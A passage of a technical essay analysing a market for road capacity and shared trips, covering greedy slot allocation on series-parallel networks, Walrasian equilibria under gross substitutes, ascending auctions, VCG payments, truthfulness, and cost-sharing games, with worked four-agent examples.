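$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(b_i)\,d_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(b_i) - g(b_{i+1})\big)\,D_i.$$

The differences in the brackets are all nonnegative, so minimizing every $D_i$ at once minimizes the cost. The greedy slots do this on a series-parallel network, because for any number of vehicles, the quickest greedy slots have the lowest combined travel time possible for that many vehicles. The agents' preferences affect only the brackets, so they don't affect which slots are best.

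The claim about combined travel times can be proved by building up the network one join at a time. It is trivially true for a single edge. When two parts join end to end, every vehicle crosses both, and the greedy algorithm pairs their slots in order of speed, starting with the quickest in each. Its first $i$ slots therefore use the $i$ quickest in each part, so no other plan can achieve a lower combined travel time for $i$ vehicles in either part.

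When two parts join side by side, each vehicle uses only one of them, and the greedy algorithm merges their lists of slots in order of travel time. Any other plan divides the vehicles between the two parts, and in each part it does no better than using that part's quickest slots. The first $i$ slots on the merged list are at least as quick as any other $i$ slots from the two lists.

There are also enough slots. Joining two parts end to end gives the smaller of their slot counts, and joining them side by side gives the sum. In both cases this is the most vehicles the network can carry, so the greedy solution is a *maximum flow*. Wolfgang Bein, Peter Brucker and Arie Tamir proved this for series-parallel networks in 1985. Amin and colleagues use their result, then apply induction over joins to the weighted time cost by swapping small amounts of one coalition for another.

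The argument also holds for fractions of vehicles, so restricting trips to the greedy slots loses no value even compared with the best fractional allocation. It still works when agents differ in how much they dislike sharing. For the twelve fussy and tolerant agents on two parallel roads, the first step correctly gives one slot on each road, and the problem arises only when agents are assigned to those slots. The argument requires all agents to have the same origin and destination, and value to fall linearly with travel time.

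### What goes wrong on a Wheatstone network

On the Wheatstone network with three agents, the greedy algorithm gives one slot to the middle route, the quickest. That blocks the other two routes, so the algorithm stops with a single slot, although two vehicles could use the upper and lower routes.

The best plan for one vehicle is therefore not part of the best plan for two. Standard maximum-flow algorithms deal with this by letting a later vehicle undo part of an earlier one's route. A second vehicle would enter by $e_3$, cancel the first vehicle's use of the cross-link, and leave by $e_2$, so that the two end up on the upper and lower routes. This finds the maximum flow, but it does not produce one list of slots that suits everybody.

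No such list exists here, because when two of these agents travel, they should share a vehicle on the middle route, but when four travel, they should fill a vehicle on each of the outer routes. A planner therefore has to know who is travelling before dividing the capacity.

### Agents as goods and slots as buyers

Once the slots are fixed, the second step is to divide the agents among them. Amin and colleagues do this by reversing the roles in the market, so that each slot is a buyer, the agents are the goods, and an agent's price is the utility that the agent ends up with. The idea comes from a 1982 paper on job matching by Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, in which firms compete for workers. Here the buyer for a slot hires passengers, receives the value of the trip, and gives each of them their utility, and the remaining value is the toll.

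A *Walrasian equilibrium* of this auxiliary economy assigns agents to buyers and sets a price for each agent so that each buyer holds a set of agents that gives the largest possible surplus at those prices, and any agent whom no buyer holds has a price of zero. The first condition amounts to stability, because if some coalition could gain by taking a route at its current toll, the buyer for a slot on that route could earn more by hiring that coalition.

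Standard theory lets a buyer purchase any set of goods and assumes *monotonicity*, which means that adding goods to a set never lowers its value. Trips do not fit this assumption. A vehicle has a limited number of seats, and an extra passenger may annoy the others by more than the journey is worth. Amin and colleagues therefore define an *augmented value function*, which gives any set of agents $\bar b$, however large, the value of the best coalition that could form within it:

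$$\bar V_r(\bar b) = \max \{\, V_r(b) : b \subseteq \bar b \ \text{and}\ b \ \text{fits in the vehicle} \,\}.$$

For example, the set of A, B and C is worth 16 on the fast route, because the best coalition within it is A and B, which leaves C over. In an equilibrium, a leftover agent must have a price of zero, since otherwise the buyer would save money by dropping the agent. The agent can therefore stay at home with a utility of zero without changing the trip's value.

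### Gross substitutes

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, but Kelso and Crawford proved that one exists if the buyers' values also satisfy *gross substitutes*. *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) explains that under this condition, demand for an item does not fall when only the prices of other items rise. Demand for left and right shoes violates the condition, because someone who can no longer afford the left shoe has no use for the right one.

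Amin and colleagues work with an equivalent definition that refers only to values. Write $f(i \mid b)$ for the amount that agent $i$ adds to the value of a set $b$, and $f(\{i,j\} \mid b)$ for what $i$ and $j$ add together. The function $f$ satisfies gross substitutes if

$$f(i \mid b') \leq f(i \mid b) \quad \text{whenever } b \subseteq b' \text{ and } i \notin b',$$

$$f(\{i,j\} \mid b) + f(k \mid b) \leq \max\big\{ f(i \mid b) + f(\{j,k\} \mid b),\ \ f(j \mid b) + f(\{i,k\} \mid b) \big\}.$$

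The first inequality requires that an agent never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. The second requires that, of the three ways to divide three agents into a pair and a single agent, none has a higher total than both of the others. For example, suppose A is already in the fast slot and the three agents to divide are B, C and D. B and C together add 6, because only one of them gets a seat and B is the better companion, and D alone adds 3, for a total of 9. B and D add 6 and C adds 5, for a total of 11. C and D add 5 and B adds 6, also for a total of 11. Two divisions tie for the highest total, so this example satisfies the second inequality.

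Amin and colleagues prove that the augmented value function satisfies both inequalities when everyone has the same sharing disutility. Their proof goes through more than a dozen cases. Looking at a buyer's demand gives a shorter argument. With equal disutility, the value of a coalition of $n$ agents is the sum of what the journey would be worth to each of them alone, minus a crowding cost that depends only on $n$:

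$$V_r(b) = \sum_{m \in b} \eta_{m,r} - c_r(n), \qquad \eta_{m,r} = \alpha_m - \beta_m d_r, \qquad c_r(n) = n\big(\Delta\alpha(n) + \Delta\beta(n)\,d_r\big).$$

At given prices, the buyer can rank the agents by $\eta_{m,r} - u_m$ and admit them from the top, as long as there is a seat and each newcomer is worth at least the extra crowding. Each additional passenger adds at least as much crowding as the one before, so the buyer can stop at the first rejection. If one agent's price rises, that agent moves down the ranking and everyone else stays in place or moves up. The buyer therefore still admits everyone else it admitted before, as gross substitutes requires.

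If agents differ in how much they dislike company, the disutility of admitting a fifth passenger depends on who the other four are, and no single ranking exists. A running cost per car is also a problem, because it can make the second passenger worth more than the first, as it does for the 101 commuters. A buyer may then want two passengers or none, and a rise in one partner's price can end demand for the other, as in the shoe example.

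### Raising utilities until the bidding stops

Kelso and Crawford's proof is also a method of computation, and Amin and colleagues adapt it for their second step. It resembles an auction with rising prices:

1. Start with every agent's utility at zero and every slot empty.
2. For each buyer, work out which further agents would add most to the surplus. The buyer keeps its present passengers at their current prices, but has to pay a small amount $\epsilon$ above the current price for each new one.
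3. If no buyer wants anyone else, stop.
4. Otherwise choose any buyer who does. Move the agents it wants into its slot, taking them from other slots if necessary, and raise their utilities by $\epsilon$.
5. Return to the second step.

When the bidding stops, the best coalition within each buyer's set becomes the trip.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the fast slot's buyer going first, the four agents settle after 22 rounds. The table shows the utilities after the first five rounds and the last two.

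| Round | Buyer | Agents it adds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | A, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Slow | A, C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | Fast | A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Slow | B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | Fast | B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 21 | Fast | B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 22 | Slow | D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The slow buyer wants C and one companion. On the slow route, C is worth 7 with A or B but only 6 with D, so in the second round the slow buyer takes A from the fast slot. The fast buyer takes A back at a higher price, because A is worth much more on the fast route. The two buyers keep competing for A and B, and each bid raises the price by another 0.1. By the end of round 21, A and B are each 1.1 more expensive than D. This is more than the extra 1 that either would add, so the slow buyer takes D. A and B then share the fast route and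 C and D share the slow one, which is the best allocation.

This works under gross substitutes because a buyer never has to release a passenger. Losing one passenger to a rival is like seeing that passenger's price rise, and a buyer with gross substitutes preferences still wants the others. As *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) explains, each buyer's holding is always part of some set that the buyer would choose at the current prices. If the goods were a pair of shoes instead, a buyer who lost the left shoe would be stuck with a right shoe they no longer wanted.

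When the procedure ends with step size $\epsilon$, each buyer's set is the best possible apart from an error of at most $\epsilon$ for each agent it might have added, so the total value falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ times the number of agents. In general, the procedure reaches the best total only in the limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. Amin and colleagues require $\epsilon$ to be less than $1/(2|M|)$, where $|M|$ is the number of agents, and state that the result is then exact. That is true if all values are whole numbers, as they are here, but the paper omits this requirement. Suppose there is one agent, whose only possible trip is worth 0.2. A step of 0.4 meets the stated condition, but no buyer would pay 0.4 for that agent, so the agent would stay at home. Expressing values in whole cents avoids the problem.

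Anyone programming the method would also need to correct a slip in the printed algorithm, which multiplies the crowding cost by travel time even though that cost already includes it. In the example, this would triple the cost of sharing on the slow road, so D would stay at home and the total would be 21.

### Why the procedure leaves agents with the lowest utilities

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the utilities in the example approach 1 for A, 1 for B, and zero for C and D. These are equilibrium utilities, with a toll of $16 - 2 = 14$ on the fast route and 6 on the slow one. The tolls of 6 and 2 used to prove the allocation optimal also support these trips, and give A, B, C and D utilities of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The agents keep 2 of the total value of 22 in the first equilibrium and 14 in the second.

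The equilibrium prices in an economy of this kind form a *lattice*, so one equilibrium has the lowest equilibrium price for every good and one has the highest. In the example, these are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (6, 4, 3, 1). All the agents therefore like the same equilibrium best.

The ascending procedure ends near the lowest utilities because it starts at zero and raises a utility only when a buyer bids for that agent. The utilities stop rising once the buyers' wishes are compatible. *Ascending auctions and Walrasian equilibrium* (2013) describes close relatives of the procedure that also start from zero and raise the prices of goods in excess demand, and *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* notes a proof that such auctions end at the minimal prices. Auction theorists call the lowest prices "buyer-optimal", as in the title of *A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian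 prices* (2023). Because the buyers in this economy are slots, these prices are the worst for travellers.

If a platform ran the procedure on reported preferences and charged agents accordingly, they would have a reason to lie. At the lowest utilities, A pays 8 for a seat worth 9. Suppose A reports that arriving is worth 11 instead of 13. The best trips stay the same, but A's reported gain from travelling is smaller, so the lowest equilibrium charges A only 7, 1 less than before. Truthful payments correspond to the highest utilities, so they need a separate calculation. Amin and colleagues use the ascending procedure only to find the trips. One could also reach the highest utilities directly by starting with high prices and lowering them. *Walrasian's Characterization and a Universal Ascending Auction* (2016) gives the rules that descending auctions must follow to end at the highest equilibrium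 prices.

### Choosing when to leave

In the basic model everyone travels at once. Amin and colleagues extend it to a period of $T$ time steps, in which each coalition also chooses a departure time $z$. Agent $m$ wants to arrive by time $\theta_m$, and the value of the trip becomes

$$v^z_{m,r}(b) = v_{m,r}(b) - \ell_m\big(\max\{0,\ z + d_r - \theta_m\}\big).$$

The last term is the cost of being late. The function $\ell_m$ can differ from agent to agent and take any shape, as long as it starts at zero and never falls as the delay grows. Arriving early costs nothing.

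An edge's capacity now limits the number of vehicles that enter it in each time step, and each edge has a separate price $\tau^t_e$ for each time of entry $t$. A coalition pays the price in force when it reaches each edge. If $d_{r,e}$ is the travel time from the origin to the start of edge $e$ along route $r$, the toll for the whole trip is

$$\sum_{e \in r} \tau_e^{\,z + d_{r,e}}.$$

Amin and colleagues prove that, on a series-parallel network, it is optimal to repeat the static division of capacity throughout the rush hour, even as people with different deadlines set off. Each route has the same $k^*_r$ slots at every departure time from 1 to $T - d_r$, the last one that still allows arrival by time $T$. The greedy algorithm therefore has to run only once.

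The proof relies on a 2011 result by Stefan Ruzika, Heike Sperber and Mechthild Steiner. They showed that on a series-parallel network the repeated flow gets as many vehicles as possible to the destination by every time $t$, namely

$$\sum_r k^*_r \max\{0,\ t - d_r\}.$$

In the bridge example, with departures at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, six vehicles can arrive by time 5, four on the fast route and two on the slow one. No other schedule gets more vehicles there by any given time, so one can move any schedule's coalitions into the repeated slots without making any of them arrive later. As in the static case, the coalitions that care most about travel time get the quickest routes. The proof relies on there being no penalty for arriving early, so it does not cover cases such as someone having to wait outside a locked office.

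The second step is the same as before, with a buyer for each combination of route and departure time. Lateness affects each agent's value for the journey separately, so it changes the rankings but not the crowding cost, and gross substitutes still holds. An equilibrium therefore exists under the same two conditions.

Deadlines can change who rides with whom. Suppose the four agents all want to arrive by time 2, and nobody may arrive after time 3. The slow route is then too slow for anyone, and the fast route has two slots, one leaving at time 1 and one at time 2. Arriving one unit late reduces the value of the trip by 2 each for A and D, and by nothing for B and C. A and D should share the first vehicle and B and C the second, for a total value of 26. Keeping the old coalitions, with A and B first, would give 24. The price of the first departure can't be lower than that of the second, because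 B and C would then switch to it. It can be at most 4 higher, because above that A and D would rather be late.

### How long the computation takes

The first step is fast, taking $O(|E||N|^2)$ time, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|N|$ is the number of junctions. Each round of the greedy algorithm finds a shortest route, which takes $O(|N|^2)$ time with Dijkstra's algorithm. Each round also uses up the capacity of at least one edge, so there are at most $|E|$ rounds. At most $|E|$ routes therefore have any slots, however many routes the network contains.

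The paper's own version of the second step is only *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning its running time depends on the size of the numbers involved and not just on how many digits they have. Each round of bidding raises at least one utility by $\epsilon$, and no utility can rise much above the most that an agent could add to a vehicle. The number of rounds is therefore at most roughly the number of agents times that maximum, divided by $\epsilon$. For the four agents, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of rounds from 22 to 202.

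The time also depends on the number of slots, which grows with road capacity. This is less of a problem because at most one slot per agent can be useful, so any slower slots beyond that number can be removed.

Amin and colleagues point out that any of the existing polynomial methods would work for the second step. One is the algorithm in Renato Paes Leme and Sam Chiu-wai Wong's *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015), which is based on repeated shortest-path calculations and lowers prices from a high starting point until they reach an equilibrium. Amin and colleagues are therefore right that the trips can be found in polynomial time, but their claim depends on these alternatives, not on the algorithm in their appendix.

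The methods for the second step need a quick way to find a buyer's favourite set of agents at given prices. One way is to add agents one at a time, always choosing the one who contributes most. According to a theorem by Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti, this works for monotone values exactly when they satisfy gross substitutes. Equal sharing disutility therefore makes the calculation manageable and guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

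Finding the edge prices is harder than finding the trips. Amin and colleagues solve the dual program with the *ellipsoid method*, which can work without a full list of constraints if there is a quick way to find one that a proposed solution violates. For each route, they build the coalition that would gain most at the proposed utilities and check whether the toll is high enough to deter it. One round of checks takes $O(|M||R|)$ time, where $|R|$ is the number of routes. The whole calculation is polynomial in $|M|$ and $|R|$, a qualification that the published version added to the preprint's claim of polynomial time.

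The qualification matters because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of edges. Suppose a road splits into two parallel branches and rejoins, thirty times in a row. This network is series-parallel and has 60 edges, but it has $2^{30}$ routes, more than a billion. The greedy algorithm would open at most 60 of them, but the price calculation would still have to check them all, because stability applies even to routes that nobody uses.

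## Setting the prices and dividing them within a coalition

In the best trips for the four agents at the bridge, A and B share the fast route and C and D share the slow one. Many different tolls support these trips, such as 6 on the fast route and 2 on the slow one, or 14 and 6. The choice of tolls determines how much of the total value of 22 goes to the agents and how much to the road authority, and whether agents have a reason to report their preferences honestly.

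### The range of equilibrium prices

At the lowest equilibrium tolls, 6 and 2, A and B pay 3 each and C and D pay 1 each. Their utilities are 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the authority collects 8. At the highest tolls, 14 and 6, A pays 8, B pays 6, C pays 4 and D pays 2. Their utilities are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the authority collects 20.

The table compares the combined utility of each pair with the most the pair could get by sharing a vehicle on either route.

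| Pair | Has at (6, 2) | Could get at (6, 2) | Has at (14, 6) | Could get at (14, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| A, C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 7 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| B, C | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| C, D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No pair can gain at either the low or the high tolls, and nobody would gain by riding alone. At the low tolls, riding alone would give C and D exactly what they already have, and A and B less. At the high tolls, every solo trip costs more than it is worth.

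The nuisance of sharing and the value of time set the lower end of the range. The slow route must cost at least 2, because C and D must each pay at least 1 for the nuisance they cause each other. The fast route must cost at least 4 more than the slow one, because C and D would each save two units of time by taking it, and each values that saving at 2.

At the upper end, C will pay at most 4 and D at most 2, so the slow route can cost at most 6. A and B value their seats at 16 in total, but each of them must keep at least 1. Either would be worth 1 more than D in the seat beside C, so if either kept less than 1, C could make that agent an offer they would both prefer. The fast route can therefore cost at most 14.

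Any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, because the conditions are linear. Tolls of 10 and 4, halfway between the ends, therefore work too. But not every fast toll works with every slow one. At tolls of 14 and 2, A and B would have only 2 between them, and they could get 4 by moving to the slow route.

These are prices for whole routes, but the market needs prices on edges. Both routes cross the bridge, so at the lowest tolls the bridge's share $t$ of each route's price can be anything from 0 to 2, leaving $6-t$ on the fast road and $2-t$ on the slow road. The revenue is $2t + (6-t) + (2-t) = 8$ for every $t$, so the authority can choose the division that is cheapest to collect. For example, it can set $t=2$ to avoid installing toll equipment on the slow road, or $t=0$ to avoid installing it on the bridge.

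Amin and colleagues prove that this conversion is always possible on a series-parallel network. If prices on the greedy slots support some set of utilities, then some edge prices support the same utilities. They again prove this by building up the network one join at a time. When two parts lie side by side, each route uses only one of them, so each part keeps its own prices. When two parts join end to end, they treat the journey as two shorter ones and assign each a share of the value of arriving.

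### Sharing and the level of tolls

If the four agents could not share, only two of them could travel. The tolls would have to be at least 8 on the fast route and 4 on the slow one to keep B off both. At these minimum tolls, A takes the fast route and has a utility of 2, C takes the slow route and has a utility of 1, and B and D stay at home with a utility of 0.

Sharing lowers the minimum tolls from 8 and 4 to 6 and 2, and raises the agents' utilities to 6, 4, 3 and 1. These utilities exclude any benefit from the toll revenue, so all four agents would be better off even if the revenue were wasted.

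Ostrovsky and Schwarz make a similar argument using William Vickrey's 1969 model of a bottleneck, with twice as many identical drivers as the road can take. Tolls alone leave the drivers no better off unless the revenue benefits them, because the toll equals the value of the time they used to spend waiting. If carpooling is also easy, the queue disappears and a driver who shares pays less than half the value of that time. Ostrovsky and Schwarz think this would make tolls more politically acceptable.

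In the four-agent example, the gain depends on the authority choosing low tolls. Sharing raises the highest equilibrium tolls from 10 and 5 to 14 and 6, because two agents together can pay more for a road than one. A and C would be worse off sharing at 14 and 6 than not sharing at 8 and 4.

### Charging agents for the loss they cause

One way to set payments ignores tolls at first and charges each agent for the loss that the agent's presence causes to everyone else. This is the *VCG payment*, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. For agent $m$ it is

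$$p^\dagger_m = S_{-m}(x^*_{-m}) - S_{-m}(x^*),$$

where $S_{-m}$ is the total value to everyone except $m$, $x^*$ is the best allocation, and $x^*_{-m}$ is the best allocation if $m$ is not there.

Without A, the best arrangement for the others puts B and C in the fast vehicle and D alone on the slow route, for a total value of $7+6+3=16$. With A present, they get $7+4+2=13$. C moves to the slow route, which lowers C's value by 2, and D gains a companion, which lowers D's value by 1. A therefore pays 3. The same calculation gives the other payments.

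| Agent | Others' total without the agent | Others' total with the agent | VCG payment | Value of trip | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 18 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 19 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 21 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The payments add up to 6 in the fast vehicle and 2 in the slow one, which are exactly the lowest equilibrium tolls.

A and B pay the same amount, and so do C and D. Members of a coalition always pay equally when everyone has the same sharing disutility. Whichever member drops out, the same seat becomes free and the remaining passengers are spared the same disutility, so the total gain to everyone else is the same. VCG payments therefore amount to a price per seat, here 3 in the fast vehicle and 1 in the slow one.

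### The agents' best equilibrium

Amin and colleagues prove that the VCG payments always belong to an equilibrium if the network is series-parallel and all agents have the same sharing disutility. In other words, there are edge prices $\tau^\dagger$ that these payments exactly cover and that satisfy the other market conditions. The equilibrium is *truthful*, meaning that no single agent can gain by misreporting preferences. Compared with any other equilibrium, with utilities $u^*$ and prices $\tau^*$, it also satisfies

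$$u^\dagger_m \geq u^*_m \ \text{ for every agent } m, \qquad \sum_e q_e\tau^\dagger_e \leq \sum_e q_e\tau^*_e.$$

So it is the best equilibrium for every agent at once, and it collects the least revenue.

No equilibrium can give an agent $m$ more than its VCG utility, $S(x^*) - S_{-m}(x^*_{-m})$, which is the amount by which the agent's presence raises the total value. If we remove $m$ from any equilibrium and leave the tolls and everyone else's utilities unchanged, every stability condition among the remaining agents still holds. By the argument used for the dual program, the remaining utilities plus the tolls must then add up to at least $S_{-m}(x^*_{-m})$, the best total without $m$. That sum equals $S(x^*) - u_m$, so $u_m$ is at most $S(x^*) - S_{-m}(x^*_{-m})$.

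It is harder to show that all agents can reach these limits together, and in some markets they can't. Suppose two people each value a journey at 7, a car costs 10 to run, and neither minds sharing. Neither would travel alone, but together they gain 4. Each person's presence therefore raises the total gain by 4, so VCG would give each of them a utility of 4 when there is only 4 to divide. They would pay 3 each, leaving them 4 short of the car's cost.

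The gross substitutes condition rules this out. Amin and colleagues apply a result of Gul and Stacchetti to the economy where slots buy agents. It states that the highest equilibrium price of each good equals what that good adds to the total value. The revenue result follows because utilities and tolls add up to the same total value in every equilibrium, so tolls are lowest when utilities are highest.

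### Why lying pays at high prices but not under VCG

If a platform charges the highest equilibrium tolls, A can gain a lot by understating $\alpha$. If A reports $\alpha = 9$ instead of 13, the reported value of the seat falls to 5, but the best trips stay the same. The highest equilibrium tolls for the reported preferences are 11 and 5, and A's part falls from 8 to 5. This raises A's true utility from 1 to 4. C also pays 1 less, so the authority collects 16 instead of 20.

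A could go further. A lower $\alpha$ reduces the reported value of every trip A might take by the same amount, so the platform has no reason to move A to another trip. At the true value of 13, A's presence adds 6 to the total, so the platform would leave A at home only if $\alpha$ fell below 7. With a report just above 7, the seat appears to be worth just over 3. Individual rationality prevents the platform from charging more than that, so A can get the payment down to almost 3, the VCG payment.

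The same trick works for any agent whose payment is above the VCG level. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that a platform that wants honest reports has to use the agents' best equilibrium.

Under VCG, A still pays $16 - 13 = 3$ if it reports $\alpha = 9$, because the calculation uses only the other agents' values. If A reported less than 7, it would lose a seat that is worth 9 to it and costs only 3.

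D would not gain by exaggerating either. If D claimed to have the same preferences as A, the platform would put D beside A in the fast vehicle and move B to the slow one. The others would get $9+3+4=16$, compared with 21 without D, so D would pay 5 for a seat worth 4.

These examples reflect a general property of VCG. If the platform chooses allocation $x$, agent $m$'s utility is

$$u_m = v_m(x) + S_{-m}(x) - S_{-m}(x^*_{-m}),$$

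where $v_m(x)$ is the true value of $m$'s trip and the other terms use the other agents' reports. Nothing $m$ reports can change the last term. The first two add up to the total value, so $m$ wants the platform to maximise that total. An honest report makes it do exactly that.

### Dividing the toll within a vehicle

Riders may divide the toll as they please, but how much choice they really have depends on the tolls.

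At the lowest tolls, only one division is stable. Every agent has the highest utility that any equilibrium allows, so nobody can pay less without giving someone else a reason to leave. At the highest tolls, A and B must each keep a utility of at least 1, and C and D can't go below zero, which again leaves only one division. At tolls in between, more than one division can be stable. For example, with tolls of 10 and 4, and C and D paying 2 each, A can pay anything from 4 to 6 of the fast toll, and B pays the rest.

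At the lowest tolls, splitting the bill equally gives the VCG payments. An equal split is stable at some higher tolls too, up to 12 and 4.

With tolls of 14 on the fast route and 6 on the slow route, an equal split fails in both vehicles. On the slow route, D would have to pay 3 for a seat worth 2, so D would stay at home. If C and D again pay 4 and 2 but A and B pay 7 each, B and C both have a utility of zero. They could gain 1 between them by sharing the slow route, where the seats are worth 3 to B and 4 to C and the toll is 6. To keep B in the fast vehicle, A has to pay 8 and let B pay 6.

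### Games in which agents split fixed costs

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the costs are fixed in advance and a rule divides them. In a *cost-sharing connection game*, each agent chooses a path through a network, and the users of each edge share its cost. The counterpart of stability is a *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition can reduce every member's cost by changing its paths.

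Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong equilibrium in cost sharing connection games*, compared two ways of splitting the cost of edges that have no capacity limits. If agents may divide the cost of an edge in any way, every strong equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. If they must split it equally, the total can be higher, but is at most $H(n) = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ times the lowest with $n$ agents. For 100 agents this is about 5.2. When everyone has the same origin and destination, a strong equilibrium always exists under either rule. With equal splitting, for example, it is a strong equilibrium for all the agents to take the cheapest path together.

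Capacity limits make this harder, because the cheapest path may not have room for everyone. In *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?*, Feldman and Geri (2016) studied equal splitting when each edge can take only a limited number of agents. They give an example with two agents and no strong equilibrium. One route is a direct edge costing 1. The other is a shared edge costing 1.2, followed by an edge costing either 0.1 or 0.5. The direct edge and the 0.1 edge each have room for one agent.

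If one agent takes the direct edge, the other pays 1.3 for the shared edge and the cheap one. Both would pay less if they used the shared edge together. The agent on the direct edge would switch to the shared and cheap edges and pay 0.7 instead of 1, while the other would switch from the cheap edge to the more expensive one and pay 1.1 instead of 1.3. But the agent paying 1.1 would then prefer the direct edge at 1, so the two would stop sharing.

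If the more expensive edge also has room for only one agent, a side payment would solve the problem. The agent paying 0.7 could cover between 0.1 and 0.3 of the other's cost, and neither would want to leave. With that capacity limit, their total of 1.8 is the lowest possible, so they couldn't gain by moving together either. But the equal-split rule prevents this payment.

Feldman and Geri proved that, with capacity limits and equal splitting, a strong equilibrium is guaranteed only on networks made by joining sets of parallel paths end to end. The bridge followed by two roads has this shape. A bypass around the whole network would leave it series-parallel but give it the shape of their example, so a strong equilibrium would no longer be guaranteed.

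Strong equilibria can also be wasteful. On networks where a strong equilibrium always exists, the total cost is at most $H(n)$ times the minimum. On series-parallel networks in general, it can be $n$ times the minimum. On other networks there is no limit, even with two agents. A coordinator who proposes the best strong equilibrium would not greatly improve these worst cases.

The capacity market avoids these problems on series-parallel networks with equal sharing disutility, because tolls adjust to demand and passengers can divide them unequally. Its stability condition is stricter than strong equilibrium, because a coalition can break up a market outcome if its members gain in total, since they can compensate each other. In the cost-sharing game, every member has to gain directly.

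Letting agents divide costs freely does not guarantee stability. In *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, Hoefer studied games that allow any division of costs, including facility location, where customers share the cost of opening the facilities they use. He found that the integrality gap of a suitable linear program determines whether a strong equilibrium exists, much as it determines whether edge prices exist in the capacity market.

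### Limits of the truthfulness result

Economists have long had doubts about using VCG in practice. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) tried to explain why the multi-item version was so little used despite its popularity among academics. That version has since had some large applications, including Facebook's advertising auctions.

Ausubel and Milgrom list four weaknesses: revenue can be low or even zero, extra bidders or higher bids can reduce it, losing bidders can profit by colluding, and one bidder can profit by posing as several. They trace these problems to bidders for whom items are not substitutes. Here each agent wants only one seat, and seats are substitutes for one another, so the market described by the theorem avoids the worst of these problems. In the example, the extra demand from D increases revenue by raising the lowest tolls from 2 and 0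 to 6 and 2.

Agents can still gain by lying together. Suppose C and D both claim not to care how long the journey takes. C reports $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0$, and D reports $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=0$, so their reported values for the slow route stay the same. The trips don't change, and C and D still pay 1 each. But neither appears to want a seat on the fast route, so A and B each pay only 1, for the nuisance they cause each other. A and B save 4 in total, and they can pay C and D for their help. The authority's revenue falls from 8 to 4.

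This scheme works only if both C and D lie. If only C lied, D would still appear to want the seat, and A and B would still pay 3 each. On a busy road, such a ring would be hard to organise because it would have to include nearly everyone who might take the seats. A company that submits reports on behalf of many riders could organise one more easily.

The tolls also raise only 8, when the same trips could bring in 20. This doesn't matter to a planner who cares only about total value, but it does if the tolls have to pay for the road. The authority could choose an equilibrium with higher prices, but agents would then have a reason to falsify the reports it relies on.

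Another difficulty is that the platform has to know how much agents dislike sharing. In the market Amin and colleagues described in 2021, agents report this along with their other preferences. But in the section on truthfulness, they assumed that all agents have the same sharing disutility and that the platform already knows it, so agents could misreport only $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

VCG would also give agents a reason to report their sharing disutility honestly, because the general argument works for any kind of preference. But the payments may no longer correspond to tolls. If the reports differ, as with the fussy and tolerant agents on two parallel roads, there may be no equilibrium for the payments to match. The platform could estimate a common figure from past choices, but the theorem would then hold only to the extent that the figure suited everyone. It could also group agents by sharing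 disutility, though agents might then misreport their group.

The result relies on a central platform that sees everyone's reports. To find the payments, the platform solves the assignment problem once with all the agents and once with each agent removed in turn, so a thousand agents require 1,001 calculations. The slots stay the same each time, so the platform repeats only the second step of the computation.

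Amin and colleagues assume that the platform charges no fee and note that a constant fee would not change their results. That is right if each rider pays the fee, but a fee per vehicle would act like a running cost, which can leave the market without an equilibrium. Ostrovsky and Schwarz leave open how platforms would operate and compete. If there were several platforms, none would have all the reports that the VCG calculation needs.

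The authority could do without reports by posting the lowest tolls and letting riders make their own arrangements, since only one division of those tolls is stable, but it would still have to find those tolls. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that an authority could manage traffic using only data on flows, without estimating anyone's preferences. The authority could tell from such data when tolls are too low, because queues would form, but it could not tell tolls of 6 and 2 from tolls of 14 and 6, because the roads are exactly full at both. To find the lowest tolls, it would have to keep reducing them until a queue began to form.

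## What to do when edge prices fail: prices by route and by group

When no edge prices can support the best allocation, the authority can use more specific prices. On a network that is not series-parallel, it can set a price for each route. If agents differ in how much they dislike sharing, it can sort them into groups, give each group its own part of the road capacity, and charge each group its own tolls. If both problems occur, it can combine the two methods. Amin and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in each of these cases, but in a weaker sense than with edge prices, because a planner decides in advance how many vehicles may take each route.

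### Pricing whole routes

A *route-specific price* $\lambda_r$ is what one vehicle pays to travel the whole of route $r$. Edge prices are a special case in which $\lambda_r$ is the sum of the prices of the edges along the route. As Amin and colleagues noted in 2023, some route-specific prices cannot be written as such a sum. Suppose a driver chooses between roads $a$ and $b$, and then between roads $c$ and $d$. Under edge prices, if the routes $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ are both free, then all four roads are free, so the route $a$–$d$ must be free too. With route-specific prices, the authority could charge for $a$–$d$ alone, but it would have to track each vehicle through the network.

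The existence proof is short when everyone has the same sharing disutility:

1. Choose a whole number of slots for each route, so that no edge has more vehicles than it can take.
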